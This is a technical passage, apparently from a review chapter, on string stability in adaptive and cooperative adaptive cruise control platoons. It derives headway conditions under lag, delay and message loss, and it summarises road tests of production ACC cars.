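where a₀ is the acceleration of the car ahead and ka is the feedforward gain. At ka = 0 this is ordinary ACC. Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, analyse the same law with an actuator lag. They rule out negative values of ka, which would make the follower brake when its predecessor accelerates.

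Assume again that the car delivers its commanded acceleration at once and that messages arrive without delay. The steps that gave the ACC transfer function now give

G(s) = (ka·s² + k2s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + hk1)s + k1).

The denominator has not changed, so neither has plant stability. Feedforward affects how the follower responds to its predecessor, but not how it settles after a disturbance of its own. To find the string-stability condition, set s = jω and subtract the squared magnitude of the numerator from that of the denominator. The result is

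ω² [(1 − ka²)ω² + k1(h²k1 + 2hk2 − 2(1 − ka))].

For ka between 0 and 1, the first term in the square bracket is never negative, and at low frequencies it vanishes. The line is therefore string stable exactly when

h²k1 + 2hk2 ≥ 2(1 − ka).

The right-hand side was 2 for ACC. Feedforward shrinks it in proportion, so the same gains work at a shorter headway:

| Feedforward gain ka | Shortest string-stable headway | Gap at 30 m/s with r = 2 m |
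|---|---|---|
| 0 (ACC) | 1.13 s | 36 m |
| 0.25 | 0.91 s | 29 m |
| 0.5 | 0.66 s | 22 m |
| 0.75 | 0.36 s | 13 m |
| 1 | 0 | 2 m |

Feedforward still helps a great deal slightly below the threshold. At a headway of 0.6 s and ka = 0.5, the line is string unstable, but feedforward reduces the worst amplification from 13 per cent per car to about 0.2 per cent, and the line amplifies only swings that take longer than 24 seconds.

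If ka is above 1, the first term in the bracket is negative, so fast swings grow. The speed gain approaches ka for very fast swings. Each follower therefore roughly halves the effect of brief, sharp braking (or a burst of noise in the acceleration signal) when ka = 0.5, but passes it on almost undiminished when ka = 1.

The last row of the table is therefore misleading. With ka = 1 and a headway of 0.6 s, a follower reproduces 99.8 per cent of a swing with a period of 0.6 s, so it passes the test by only 0.2 per cent. If each message arrives 0.1 s late, the received acceleration no longer lines up with the radar terms, and the follower amplifies swings with a period of about 0.9 s by 5 per cent. Lengthening the headway cannot prevent amplification in this model, because the follower always amplifies some faster swing. At ka = 0.5, the required headway stays at 0.66 s with the same delay,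 because each car damps fast swings so strongly that the slight mistiming does not make it amplify them.

### Filtering the command

Lowering ka weakens the signal at every frequency, although only the high frequencies cause problems. Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues developed a better-known CACC law, often called the Ploeg controller, that uses the predecessor's full command but smooths it.

The spacing policy determines the amount of smoothing. If a follower holds the gap r + hv perfectly, its speed equals its predecessor's speed passed through the filter 1/(hs + 1). If the two cars also respond identically to commands, the follower's commanded acceleration must be its predecessor's command passed through the same filter. So when the car ahead suddenly commands braking, the follower's command should build up gradually, as if through an actuator lag of h seconds, because braking harder at first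 would open the gap beyond its target.

Write e for the spacing error, gap − r − hv, and u₀ for the predecessor's commanded acceleration. The controller first computes the feedback correction k1e + k2 de/dt from the radar and the car's own speed. It adds u₀ from the radio and passes the sum through the filter:

u = (u₀ + k1e + k2 de/dt) / (hs + 1).

The controller sends its output u to the car's own engine and brakes, and by radio to the car behind. In the time domain, the controller is a differential equation that a computer can use to update u at each step: h du/dt = −u + u₀ + k1e + k2 de/dt.

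With identical cars and no message delay, the predecessor's command cancels out of the equation for the spacing error, which becomes

τ d³e/dt³ + d²e/dt² + k2 de/dt + k1e = 0.

If the error starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the predecessor does. Any other error decays to zero if k2 is greater than k1τ, which for the example's gains means a lag τ below 1.2 s. The feedback is needed only when something disturbs the ideal case, such as a gust or a difference between the two cars.

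For the effect of a late message, let K(s) = k2s + k1 represent the feedback, P(s) = 1/(s²(τs + 1)) the car's response from command to position, and D(s) = e^(−θs) a message delay of θ seconds. The speed transfer function is

G(s) = [1/(hs + 1)] × [D(s) + P(s)K(s)] / [1 + P(s)K(s)].

Without delay, D is 1, the second fraction cancels, and G(s) = 1/(hs + 1), whose gain is below 1 at every frequency above zero. With a delay, the second fraction can exceed 1, but the first falls as the frequency rises and compensates if the headway is long enough. For the example's gains and cars without lag, a message delay of 0.1 s requires a headway of at least 0.59 s, whereas no headway was enough for the unfiltered law at ka = 1.

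If the messages stop altogether, D is zero, and what remains is

G(s) = [1/(hs + 1)] × P(s)K(s) / [1 + P(s)K(s)].

Deleting u₀ leaves a form of ACC, since the law then uses only radar and the car's own speed. It performs worse than the ordinary ACC law because the filter now slows down the feedback as well. With the example's gains and no lag, it needs a headway of 2.2 s, about twice the 1.13 s of the ordinary law. At 0.6 s, each car would enlarge the worst swing by 50 per cent. Deleting u₀ is therefore a bad way to handle a radio failure. The car should at least change to a different feedback law and open the gap.

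### One predecessor, several, or the leader

Both laws use messages only from the car directly ahead. Radio can also provide data from cars that the radar cannot see, which can allow an even shorter headway. Researchers call the pattern of who receives data from whom the information flow topology.

Darbha and colleagues compare several topologies for vehicles whose actuator lag is unknown but does not exceed τ₀, and they require string stability for every lag up to that maximum. ACC then needs a headway of at least 2τ₀. If each vehicle receives the position and speed of r vehicles ahead, the minimum falls to 4τ₀/(1 + r). If it also receives their accelerations, the minimum is 2τ₀/(1 + r). For trucks with a maximum lag of 0.5 s, the figure that they treat as typical, these formulas give:

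| Vehicles ahead supplying data | Position and speed only | With acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s | 0.50 s |
| 2 | 0.67 s | 0.33 s |
| 3 | 0.50 s | 0.25 s |
| 5 | 0.33 s | 0.17 s |

At 30 m/s, a headway of 1 s means a gap of about 30 m, which is reportedly too long to save a noticeable amount of fuel. Using acceleration data from one predecessor halves the minimum headway. Each additional source reduces it by less, from 0.17 s for the second to only 0.03 s for the fifth. Data from the immediate predecessor and the r-th vehicle ahead give the same minimum headway as data from all r vehicles, so a truck could use two sources instead of five.

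These formulas depend on a debatable choice of target distance. Darbha and colleagues set the target distance to the second car ahead at twice the follower's own headway distance. Suppose the headway is 0.5 s, the follower drives at 20 m/s and the car ahead of it drives at 25 m/s. Leaving out standstill distances, the follower's target is 20 m behind the second car. But its target gap to the first car is 10 m, and the first car's own target gap is 12.5 m, which add up to 22.5 m. The targets agree only when all the cars drive at the same speed. Bian, Zheng and colleagues, in *Reducing Time Headway for Platooning of Connected Vehicles via V2V Communication*, remove this conflict by adding up the individual cars' target gaps, which requires the speeds of the cars in between. They also prove that the minimum headway falls as the number of predecessors rises, so the benefit doesn't come from the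 inconsistent targets. However, they assume that messages arrive instantly and are never lost.

Communication delay strengthens the case for using messages from the second car ahead as well as the first. When the second car ahead brakes, its message reaches both cars behind it at the same time, so the follower can begin to respond without waiting for the car in between to react and send its own message. Ploeg et al. designed controllers that look one or two cars ahead, and found the two-car version particularly effective when the communication delay was larger.

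*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) describes a simple controller whose command is the sum of a feedback term and two feedforward terms, one for each of the two cars ahead. The first follower has only the leader ahead of it, so it uses one feedforward term. The feedback term multiplies the spacing error by ω² and the error's rate of change by ω, so the designer has only one feedback parameter to adjust for string stability.

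Darbha and colleagues point out that data from a finite number of predecessors is not enough for vehicles to follow at a fixed distance. In their formulas, the headway approaches zero as the number of predecessors grows but never reaches it. Fixed-distance platoons therefore rely on data from the leader, as *A Review on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) Systems* (2018) also concludes.

A small change to the ACC law shows why the leader's speed is so useful. Drop the headway and add a term for the leader's speed vL:

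a = k1(gap − r) + k2(v₀ − v) + k3(vL − v).

Subtract the equation for one follower from that for the car ahead of it, and the leader's speed cancels. The ratio of their spacing errors is

(k2s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + k3)s + k1),

which is the ACC transfer function with k3 in place of hk1. The leader term therefore damps spacing errors exactly as a headway would, but the gap doesn't have to grow with speed. The example's gains needed h = 1.13 s, so here they need k3 = 0.5 × 1.13, or about 0.57 per second. With that value, the cars can keep a fixed distance at any speed, as long as lag and delay are negligible.

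Using the leader's data makes every follower depend on one transmitter. Each follower must receive the leader's messages, over a distance that grows with the platoon, and all of them lose the extra damping if that radio fails. Bian and colleagues mention an alternative, controllers that respond differently to the cars ahead and behind, but the gains of these controllers may have to increase with the size of the platoon. Leader data suit a few trucks that set out together, but a time headway with data from one or two predecessors is more practical in ordinary traffic, where cars join and leave and there is no formal leader.

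### Predictive and H-infinity controllers

All these laws have fixed gains, which a designer chooses before checking string stability. H-infinity control instead makes string stability part of the design problem. The H-infinity norm of a transfer function is its largest gain over all frequencies, so requiring that the speed gain never exceed 1 is the same as requiring that the H-infinity norm of G be at most 1. A design program searches for the controller that minimises the largest gain from disturbances to quantities such as spacing error and control effort, each weighted by its importance at each frequency.

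Ploeg et al. include string stability among the specifications of this search, so the resulting controllers satisfy it by the energy measure, and they tested the method on three passenger cars. *Multi-Objective H∞ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* treats ACC and CACC in a similar way. It combines the stability of the individual system and string stability in one optimisation problem, because conventional H-infinity design guarantees only the former. Both methods run the optimisation once, before the car drives, and produce a fixed linear controller whose guarantee depends on the accuracy of the vehicle model and delay used in the calculation.

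Model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control, optimises acceleration commands while the car is driving. At each step, the controller uses a vehicle model to predict the next few seconds under different command sequences. It picks the sequence that minimises an objective, typically a weighted sum of spacing errors, speed differences and harsh commands, subject to limits on braking and a minimum gap. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. A predecessor that runs the same kind of controller can broadcast its planned accelerations, which give the follower more information than the predecessor's current acceleration alone.

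The limits are the main reason to use this controller, but they also make it nonlinear, so the frequency test no longer applies. In *A Receding Horizon Approach to String Stable Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Kianfar, Falcone and Fredriksson therefore restate string stability as a criterion on the accelerations of the predecessor and follower over time. Their controller must weaken acceleration waves from the car ahead while avoiding a rear-end collision. They tested it in simulation and experiments.

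Avoiding a collision and maintaining string stability can conflict in an emergency stop, and a fixed-gain law has no explicit way to resolve this. In a predictive controller, the designer can give the collision limit priority and relax the string-stability requirement, but the car must then solve an optimisation problem several times a second.

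## What lag, delay and lost messages do to the safe headway

Cars take time to deliver the acceleration that CACC commands, and the messages they receive can be late, inaccurate or missing. These faults enter the control loop at different places, but they all increase the minimum headway at which a line of cars is string stable.

### Actuator lag

Lag adds one term, τs³, to the denominator of the speed transfer function. For the ACC law with gains k1 and k2,

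G(s) = (k2s + k1) / (τs³ + s² + (k2 + hk1)s + k1).

Subtracting the squared magnitude of the numerator from that of the denominator, as before, leaves

ω² [τ²ω⁴ + (1 − 2τ(k2 + hk1))ω² + k1(h²k1 + 2hk2 − 2)].

The last term in the bracket gives the condition for a car without lag, which sets a lower limit on the gains by requiring k2 + hk1/2 to be at least 1/h. The middle term sets an upper limit. It turns negative when k2 + hk1 exceeds 1/(2τ), and swings at intermediate frequencies can then grow. Gains that meet both limits exist only if 1/h is smaller than 1/(2τ), so the headway must exceed 2τ. The τ²ω⁴ term allows gains somewhat above the upper limit, but never a headway below 2τ.

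Feedforward lowers both limits, to (1 − ka)/h and (1 − ka²)/(2τ), and the minimum headway becomes 2τ/(1 + ka). For r predecessors with equal gains, Darbha and colleagues derive a minimum of 4τ₀/((1 + r)(1 + r·ka)), where τ₀ is again the largest possible lag and r·ka must stay below 1. The simpler formula, 2τ₀/(1 + r), is the best case, with r·ka just under 1. More moderate gains need longer headways. For τ₀ = 0.5 s:

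| Data from | ka | Minimum headway |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only (ACC) | 0 | 1.00 s |
| One predecessor | 0.25 | 0.80 s |
| One predecessor | 0.5 | 0.67 s |
| Two predecessors | 0.25 | 0.44 s |
| Three predecessors | 0.25 | 0.29 s |

These figures apply when the cars are identical and never reach their acceleration limits, messages arrive without delay or error, and k1 and k2 can be chosen freely. With the example's gains (k1 = 0.5, k2 = 0.6) and a lag of 0.5 s, ACC needs a headway of 1.16 s and CACC with ka = 0.5 needs 0.70 s, both fairly close to their minimums. Darbha et al. also report Ploeg's observation that three trucks driving without radio data became string unstable at a headway of about 0.35 s.

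Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, replace the lag with a pure delay, which is a harsher model of a slow car. They prove that the same three formulas still work if τ₀ is the longest possible delay. Consistent with this, a pure delay of 0.5 s with the example's gains requires a headway of 1.15 s for ACC and 0.70 s for CACC, almost exactly what the lag requires. The proof also rules out ka = 1, just as a message delay does.

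The title claims slightly more than the theorems prove. They show that suitable gains exist above these headways, but not that every shorter headway must fail, although a simulated platoon of ten followers did become string unstable at 0.6 s when the formula required 0.67 s. The gains in the simulations are also weak. At a headway of 0.7 s, k1 is only 0.06, so a follower takes about 11 s to remove most of a spacing error. With three predecessors and a headway of 0.32 s, it takes about 20 s. The gains are weak partly because the proof relies on simplified conditions, which exclude some stronger gains that would work.

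The formulas for multiple-predecessor following (MPF) don't apply at the front of the platoon, where the first follower has only one car ahead of it. Ma and co-authors use a headway of 0.7 s for the first follower, 0.5 s for the second and 0.32 s for the rest. In *Minimum Time Headway in Platooning Systems Under the MPF Topology*, Abolfazli, Besselink and Charalambous (2023) simulated a platoon that met their string-stability condition but still had a collision. Longer headways for the first few cars prevented it.

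### The low-level controller

The lag τ depends on the low-level controller, the lower of the car's two control layers, as well as on the engine and brakes. Carmakers rarely publish this controller's software, so Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Openpilot runs on production cars and uses the factory radar but overrides the factory ACC software.

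In Openpilot, the radar provides the gap and the speed of the car ahead 20 times a second. A planner, which corresponds to the car-following laws discussed so far, turns these into a target speed or acceleration. The low-level controller runs five times for each planner update. It moves a setpoint towards the target, within acceleration limits, and computes the error between the setpoint and the car's actual speed. It adds a proportional term, which responds to the present error, to an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error. If the planner supplies a target acceleration, the controller adds that too, as feedforward. A function then converts the sum to a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle).

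Zhou and colleagues prove that Openpilot's simpler planner can easily be string stable if the car tracks its targets perfectly. If the car tracks them slowly, the follower slows too late when the leader brakes, and the gap shrinks more than planned. To recover the gap, the planner lowers its target speed by more than the leader slowed, so the disturbance grows. Slow tracking can come from low gains or from what Zhou and colleagues call a weak actuator, one that delivers less acceleration than the controller commands.

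In simulation, a stronger actuator or a doubled proportional gain improved string stability. Doubling the feedforward gain also helped, but made the car oscillate in steady driving. The integral term caused overshoot because it builds up while the follower is catching up with its target and then pushes the car past it. Removing the term eliminated the overshoot, but a car needs it to hold its speed on a hill. In a real drive with a 2019 Honda Civic, the follower overshot the leader's speed when the integral term was large and the other two were near zero or negative. This single episode confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

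An inaccurate model of the low-level controller can also mislead the designer. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle*, ran two modified Changan cars through 21 car-following tests and recorded both the commanded and the actual acceleration. They fitted three models to the data and calculated the shortest string-stable time gap for ACC under each:

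| Model of the car's response | Mean squared error, (m/s²)² | Shortest time gap |
|---|---|---|
| First-order lag of 1.08 s | 0.26 | 2.2 s |
| Second-order response with a delay of 0.78 s | 0.12 | 1.9 s |
| Second-order response with an inner feedback loop and a delay of 0.79 s | 0.09 | 3.5 s |

The first result is twice the lag. The third model fits best and requires a headway 1.3 s longer than the standard model does, which would cut lane capacity by about a third. However, its fitted parameters imply that the car would eventually deliver only about 36 per cent of a constant command, which is hard to believe. String stability depends heavily on slow changes, and tests with oscillating speeds may reveal little about them, so the model's 3.5 s headway is doubtful. The experiment still shows how much the calculated headway can change when a plausible model is replaced with a slightly better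 one.

### Predicting past the actuator delay

If a car takes D seconds to act on a command, its controller always reacts to out-of-date information. Suppose D is 0.7 s and the controller of a car travelling at 30 m/s has commanded 2 m/s² of braking for the last 0.7 s. The speedometer still reads 30 m/s, so an ordinary controller would command more braking, even though the commands already sent will reduce the speed to 28.6 m/s.

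Predictor feedback corrects for this by applying an ordinary ACC law to a forecast of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them D seconds from now. The controller forecasts the car's own speed by adding the effect of its commands over the last D seconds to its present speed. It forecasts the speed of the car ahead in the same way, provided that car broadcasts its commanded accelerations, and it uses this radio data only to improve the forecast. It then calculates the future gap from the present gap and the two speed forecasts.

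*Robust String Stability and Safety of CTH Predictor-Feedback CACC* (Bekiaris-Liberis, 2023) proves that, under a constant time headway (CTH) policy, suitable gains make the line string stable for any delay and any headway, whether swings are measured by their energy or their peak. In the main example, the delay is 0.7 s and the headway is 0.75 s, whereas the formula for ordinary ACC would require a headway of 1.4 s. Without the predictor, the gains in this example would more than triple the size of swings with a period of about three seconds.

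The controller needs a value for the delay D, and a wrong value weakens the result. With a true delay of 0.7 s, the speed gain stayed at or below 1 for assumed delays from 0.5 to 0.9 s. In a simulation with an uncertain delay, the cars oscillated and overshot but still passed the energy test.

Even with a forecast, the car cannot respond during the delay. In another simulation, a car travelling at 10 m/s cuts in 13.55 m ahead of a platoon travelling at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 3.5 m before the first follower can react, and the proof that no collision occurs requires an initial gap of at least 13.5 m. The method also assumes that the predecessor's commands arrive instantly, so it compensates only for delay in the car's response, not for communication delay.

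### Late messages

A message delay of θ seconds changes only the feedforward term in the numerator, from ka·s² to ka·s²e^(−θs), so plant stability is again unaffected. Abolfazli and her co-authors prove the same for cars that use data from several predecessors, as long as the leader holds a constant speed.

Delay does change the speed gain. In a sine wave, acceleration peaks a quarter of a cycle before speed, so it gives the follower early warning. Delay brings part of the acceleration signal into step with the speed signal. The follower then reacts more strongly to its predecessor's speed, but no more strongly to its own, and amplifies the swing. In the string-stability condition, the delay subtracts roughly 2·ka·k2·θ from the middle term, which actuator lag also reduces, so a car with a large lag tolerates less message delay.

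For the example's gains with ka = 0.5 and a lag of 0.5 s, the shortest string-stable headways are:

| Message delay | Shortest headway |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 s |
| 0.1 s | 0.74 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.81 s |
| 0.3 s | 0.92 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.31 s |
| No messages (ACC) | 1.16 s |

At ten messages a second, a working radio link increases the safe headway only slightly. But once the delay exceeds about 0.45 s, the car could follow more closely by ignoring the messages.

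A car following several predecessors can measure the nearest one almost instantly by radar, but it gets data about the cars further ahead by radio, with a delay. For this case, Abolfazli et al. derive a minimum headway equal to the larger of 2(τ + r·ka·θ)/r and 2τ/(2r·ka + 1). Their controller also subtracts the car's own acceleration from each predecessor's, so the formulas differ from those above. With three predecessors, a lag of 0.4 s, a message delay of 0.3 s and ka = 0.3, the minimum is 0.45 s, compared with 0.29 s if messages arrived instantly.

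The formulas sometimes give a shorter minimum headway when the radar data are as late as the radio data than when they are fresh. Abolfazli, Besselink and Charalambous (2022), in *On Time Headway Selection in Platoons Under the MPF Topology*, treat a controller that receives all its data with the same delay, including data about its own car. Its minimum headway is 2(τ + θ)/(2r·ka + 1), or 0.50 s for the same values. If ka rises to 0.4, the minimum is 0.41 s when all the data are late and 0.51 s when only the radio data are. They attribute this to the fact that a controller with only late radio data compares measurements taken at different times. Both formulas come from sufficient conditions, so some of the difference may come from conservative proofs rather than from how the cars behave.

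### Noise and lost messages

A received acceleration can also be wrong. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Selection of Time Headway in Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Platoons*, assume that the error never exceeds a fixed fraction, 1/ρ, of the true value. With ρ = 5, a true braking rate of 1 m/s² may arrive as anything from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². The noise thus acts like an uncertain feedforward gain, and the other gains have to suit the whole range. The headway must then exceed

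2τ₀ × [1 − (1 − 1/ρ)ka] / [1 − (1 + 1/ρ)²ka²].

For τ₀ = 0.5 s, ka = 0.5 and ρ = 5, this is 0.94 s, against 0.67 s without noise. The best feedforward gain at this noise level is 0.32, which allows 0.87 s. At ka = 0.7 the formula gives 1.49 s, half a second more than ACC needs. Errors of 20 per cent therefore remove most of CACC's headway advantage over ACC, and relying more heavily on the radio lengthens the required headway further. The model understates the noise in steady driving, because its noise vanishes when the true acceleration is zero and a real accelerometer's does not.

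When errors are random, the same line of cars may shrink a disturbance in one run and enlarge it in another. Stochastic string stability therefore requires some statistic of the disturbance to stay within a limit that holds for lines of any length. The choice of statistic matters because if a car is 3 m too close in half of all runs and 3 m too far back in the other half, its average error is zero but its average squared error is 9 m². Ma et al. analyse the average motion of the platoon, which is the easier property to guarantee, but individual runs can be considerably worse than the average.

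The same averaging gives a rough estimate for lost messages. If a fraction p of messages is lost at random and the controller treats each missing value as zero, the average feedforward gain is (1 − p)ka, and the minimum headway becomes 2τ₀/(1 + (1 − p)ka). With τ₀ = 0.5 s and ka = 0.5, losing a fifth of the messages raises the minimum headway from 0.67 s to 0.71 s, and losing half raises it to 0.80 s. Ma and his co-authors leave lost messages to future work in their 2025 paper, so there is no equivalent estimate yet for cars with a pure actuation delay.

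Average reception is a poor guide when losses come in bursts, for example because a truck blocks the signal. A car that loses every message for ten seconds is an ACC car during that time, and a headway of 0.71 s is too short for it, however good its reception is over the whole journey. If a controller holds the last received value, every lost message makes that value another 0.1 s older. Based on the table of message delays, the controller should stop using the value after roughly four missed messages, though the table assumes a constant delay, so this is only a rough guide.

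### When the messages stop

A CACC car that loses contact with its predecessor has to find a substitute for the missing acceleration data, widen the gap, or do both. Engineers call an orderly change of this kind graceful degradation. If the example controller instead drops the feedforward term and keeps the headway at 0.74 s, the worst swing grows by 29 per cent with each car.

The substitute is an estimate of the leader's acceleration from radar data. Such estimates are noisy, so the controller has to smooth them, which delays them. Openpilot's more advanced planner, which has no radio, uses this kind of estimate. It predicts the leader's motion over the next two seconds, assuming that the leader's acceleration will fall to about half after one second and almost zero after two.

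Suppose the example controller smooths its estimate with a time constant of 0.3 s. With an actuator lag of 0.5 s, the shortest headways in the three modes are:

| Source of the predecessor's acceleration | Shortest headway | Gap at 30 m/s with r = 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, 0.1 s late | 0.74 s | 24 m |
| Radar estimate | 0.90 s | 29 m |
| None (ACC) | 1.16 s | 37 m |

The radar estimate is most useful during the change to a longer headway. At the old headway of 0.74 s, it reduces the worst amplification from 29 to about 10 per cent per car, which gives the cars time to move apart.

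Published headways suggest a similar increase. In the formulas for actuator lag, the minimum headway rises from 0.67 s with radio to 1.0 s without it. In the Infinitis that Milanés and colleagues drove, the shortest headway setting was 0.5 s longer under ACC than under CACC.

A follower driving 1 m/s slower than the car ahead takes 13 seconds to open its gap by 13 m. If ten followers lose their messages together, the last one has to drop back by about 130 m relative to the leader. It must either drive 10 m/s slower than the leader for those 13 seconds or take much longer, and in the meantime the line amplifies disturbances. If interruptions are likely to be frequent, it may be better to keep a longer headway from the start.

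False messages, whether from a faulty sensor or an attacker, enter through the same feedforward term as noise, but their errors needn't be small or random. A controller can limit their effect by capping the feedforward term and comparing each reported acceleration with the radar estimate. Using data from several predecessors can also help. Abolfazli et al. cite an analysis in which platoons with more sources of data detected and resisted attacks better than those relying only on the nearest car.

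## What road tests of ACC and CACC found

Carmakers do not publish the gains and delays of their ACC systems, so outside researchers use road tests to find out whether those systems are string stable. In one kind of test, a single production car follows a leader whose speed changes on a schedule, and the researchers fit a car-following model to the recording and check the model for string stability. In the other, they drive several cars in a line and measure whether a disturbance has grown by the time it reaches the last one.

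### Seven production cars

For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles in total, testing each at its minimum and maximum gap settings. The lead car ran on ordinary cruise control, and its driver changed the set speed with a button. In some tests the lead car alternated between 55 mph and either 49 or 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others its speed dropped by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph for five seconds and then returned to 55 mph.

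The model they fitted is the ACC law a = k1(gap − r − hv) + k2(v₀ − v), with a delay of up to 1 s on the measurements of the car ahead. By this model all seven cars were string unstable at both settings, and not narrowly. Without the delay, which only makes matters worse, string stability requires h²k1 + 2hk2 to be at least 2. The fitted values give less than half of that in every case:

| Car | h, shortest setting | h²k1 + 2hk2 | h, longest setting | h²k1 + 2hk2 |
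|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.82 s | 0.59 | 2.05 s | 0.74 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.73 s | 0.30 | 2.02 s | 0.56 |
| C, hybrid hatchback | 0.91 s | 0.51 | 1.99 s | 0.67 |
| D, compact SUV | 0.54 s | 0.32 | 1.85 s | 0.89 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 s | 0.44 | 1.79 s | 0.68 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 s | 0.30 | 1.73 s | 0.69 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 s | 0.30 | 1.76 s | 0.60 |

(The real gaps are longer than h suggests, because the fitted standstill distance r was between 5 and 15 m. Car A at its shortest setting keeps about 26 m at 50 mph, or 1.2 s of travel.)

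In all of these cars, the gain k2 was lower at the longest headway setting than at the shortest. This works against the longer headway, which should otherwise improve string stability substantially. In car A, k2 fell from 0.34 to 0.17 per second while h rose from 0.8 to 2.1 s, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. If car A kept its gains from the shortest setting, it would need a headway of about 2.5 s to be string stable, even with no delay.

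In the line test, seven copies of car A followed an automated Ford Escape at 50 mph, all at the shortest following setting. The Escape slowed to 44 mph. Each follower slowed more than the one ahead of it, and the last lost 25 mph, which took it below the speed at which its ACC switches off, so its driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over the seven followers, an average of 23 per cent per car. A 2025 review by Korbmacher and colleagues gives the final disturbance as 19 mph, but that is the amount by which it grew. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so it understated the instability, at least for car A.

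All seven systems were string unstable, but their behaviour varied widely. When Gunter and colleagues simulated the same 6 mph slowdown with the other fitted models, car F at its shortest setting had an ACC shutdown in any platoon longer than four cars, while car C had none in platoons of up to 15.

### Which disturbances grow

An unstable system doesn't amplify everything. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, ran 18 tests on a 2015 electric luxury sedan at speeds from 5 to 70 mph, and fitted the same law without a delay. Both settings were string unstable, but in very different ways:

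| Setting | Fitted h | Swings that grow | Worst growth per car | Period of the worst swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.52 s | Longer than 18 s | 15% | 31 s |
| Longest | 1.69 s | Longer than 53 s | 4.5% | 101 s |

At the longest setting, only very slow changes in speed grow as they pass down the platoon. A driver who brakes briefly and speeds up again produces mostly faster changes. In a simulation based on a recorded series of such slowdowns, a platoon of 15 of these cars at the longest setting damped the disturbance. In platoons of more than about 30, the disturbance began to grow again because its slow part had kept growing with each car. At the shortest setting, a platoon of 15 amplified the disturbance.

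This matters for reading the European tests, which at first sight contradict the American ones.

### The OpenACC campaigns

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run several test campaigns with production cars and collected the recordings in a public database. *openACC* (2020), which first described the database, covers 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial ACC. The Joint Research Centre still keeps the database open to anyone and invites other groups to contribute data (*Open ACC Database*, 2026). In one campaign, at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, five ACC cars from four manufacturers were string unstable in all the conditions tried, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 s.

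The campaign with the most cars in a line took place in October 2019 at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, rented ten cars, including three Teslas, two Audis, a Jaguar, a Toyota and a Mazda, and drove them in several orders. They chose not to fit a model and compared each car's largest speed deviation with that of the second car in the line, which is a peak measure of string stability.

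On the first day the cars circled a paved disc 300 m across behind a robotic Smart, which braked at 3 m/s² and then accelerated at 1 m/s² back to its original speed of 30 or 40 km/h. (The plan included 60 km/h, but at higher speeds the sideways forces made several cars switch off their ACC.) Over 33 such disturbances the result depended on the gap setting:

- At the shortest setting, the typical disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last.
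- At the medium setting it stayed about the same size.
- At the longest setting it shrank to about half.

So ten production cars in a row can damp a disturbance, which is compatible with Gunter and colleagues classing every car they tested as unstable at its longest setting. The Smart takes about seven seconds to slow from 40 to 20 km/h and speed up again, and the electric sedan at its longest setting also damps anything that fast. The Hungarian gaps were also longer, since at 30 km/h the "short" setting could mean more than 2 s and the "long" one more than 4 s. The Hungarian test shows that a long gap setting damps brief slowdowns in slow traffic, but it does not show string stability in the strict sense, which also requires damping slow swings in speed.

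The second day's results partly support this. The cars followed a Škoda on plain cruise control around a hilly, winding course at 30, 50 and 60 km/h. The only disturbances were the bends and slopes, which act directly on every car, not just the leader. In a short-gap run at 30 km/h, the first car slowed to 26 km/h where a downhill stretch turned uphill, and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. At the long setting, the disturbance also grew through the first cars and shrank only towards the back. Nobody crashed, but several times during the campaign a driver or the automatic emergency brake had to intervene.

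Ciuffo and colleagues also estimated each system's response time by shifting the follower's acceleration in time until it best matched the speed difference between the two cars. They discarded 152 of the 340 recordings because the match was too poor or the cars had barely interacted. From the rest, they estimated a typical response time of 1 to 1.5 s, which is shorter than the one found at AstaZero but much longer than the 0.1 s in which a radio message can arrive.

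### Public roads, and human drivers

Tests in real traffic are harder to run because other drivers cut in. In 2019 Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and automatic lane-keeping almost 500 km on public roads. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk a collision when the leader's speed oscillated. A 2021 test by Li and colleagues, with two ACC cars following a human driver, also showed growing oscillations. In the Czech Republic, a university team called AA4CC tested a line of commercial cars and also found the line unstable.

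Korbmacher and colleagues conclude from this record that the ACC systems now in commercial cars are not string stable, and that string stability depends largely on the time gap and the response time. They call their paper a meta-analysis, but it summarises earlier studies without pooling their measurements, so it adds no independent evidence. They blame manufacturers for putting comfort and smooth driving first. This is plausible because a controller that drives gently also responds slowly, and Ciuffo and colleagues point out that no regulation required carmakers to consider the traffic behind. But the explanation is hard to confirm because nobody outside the companies can see the design decisions.

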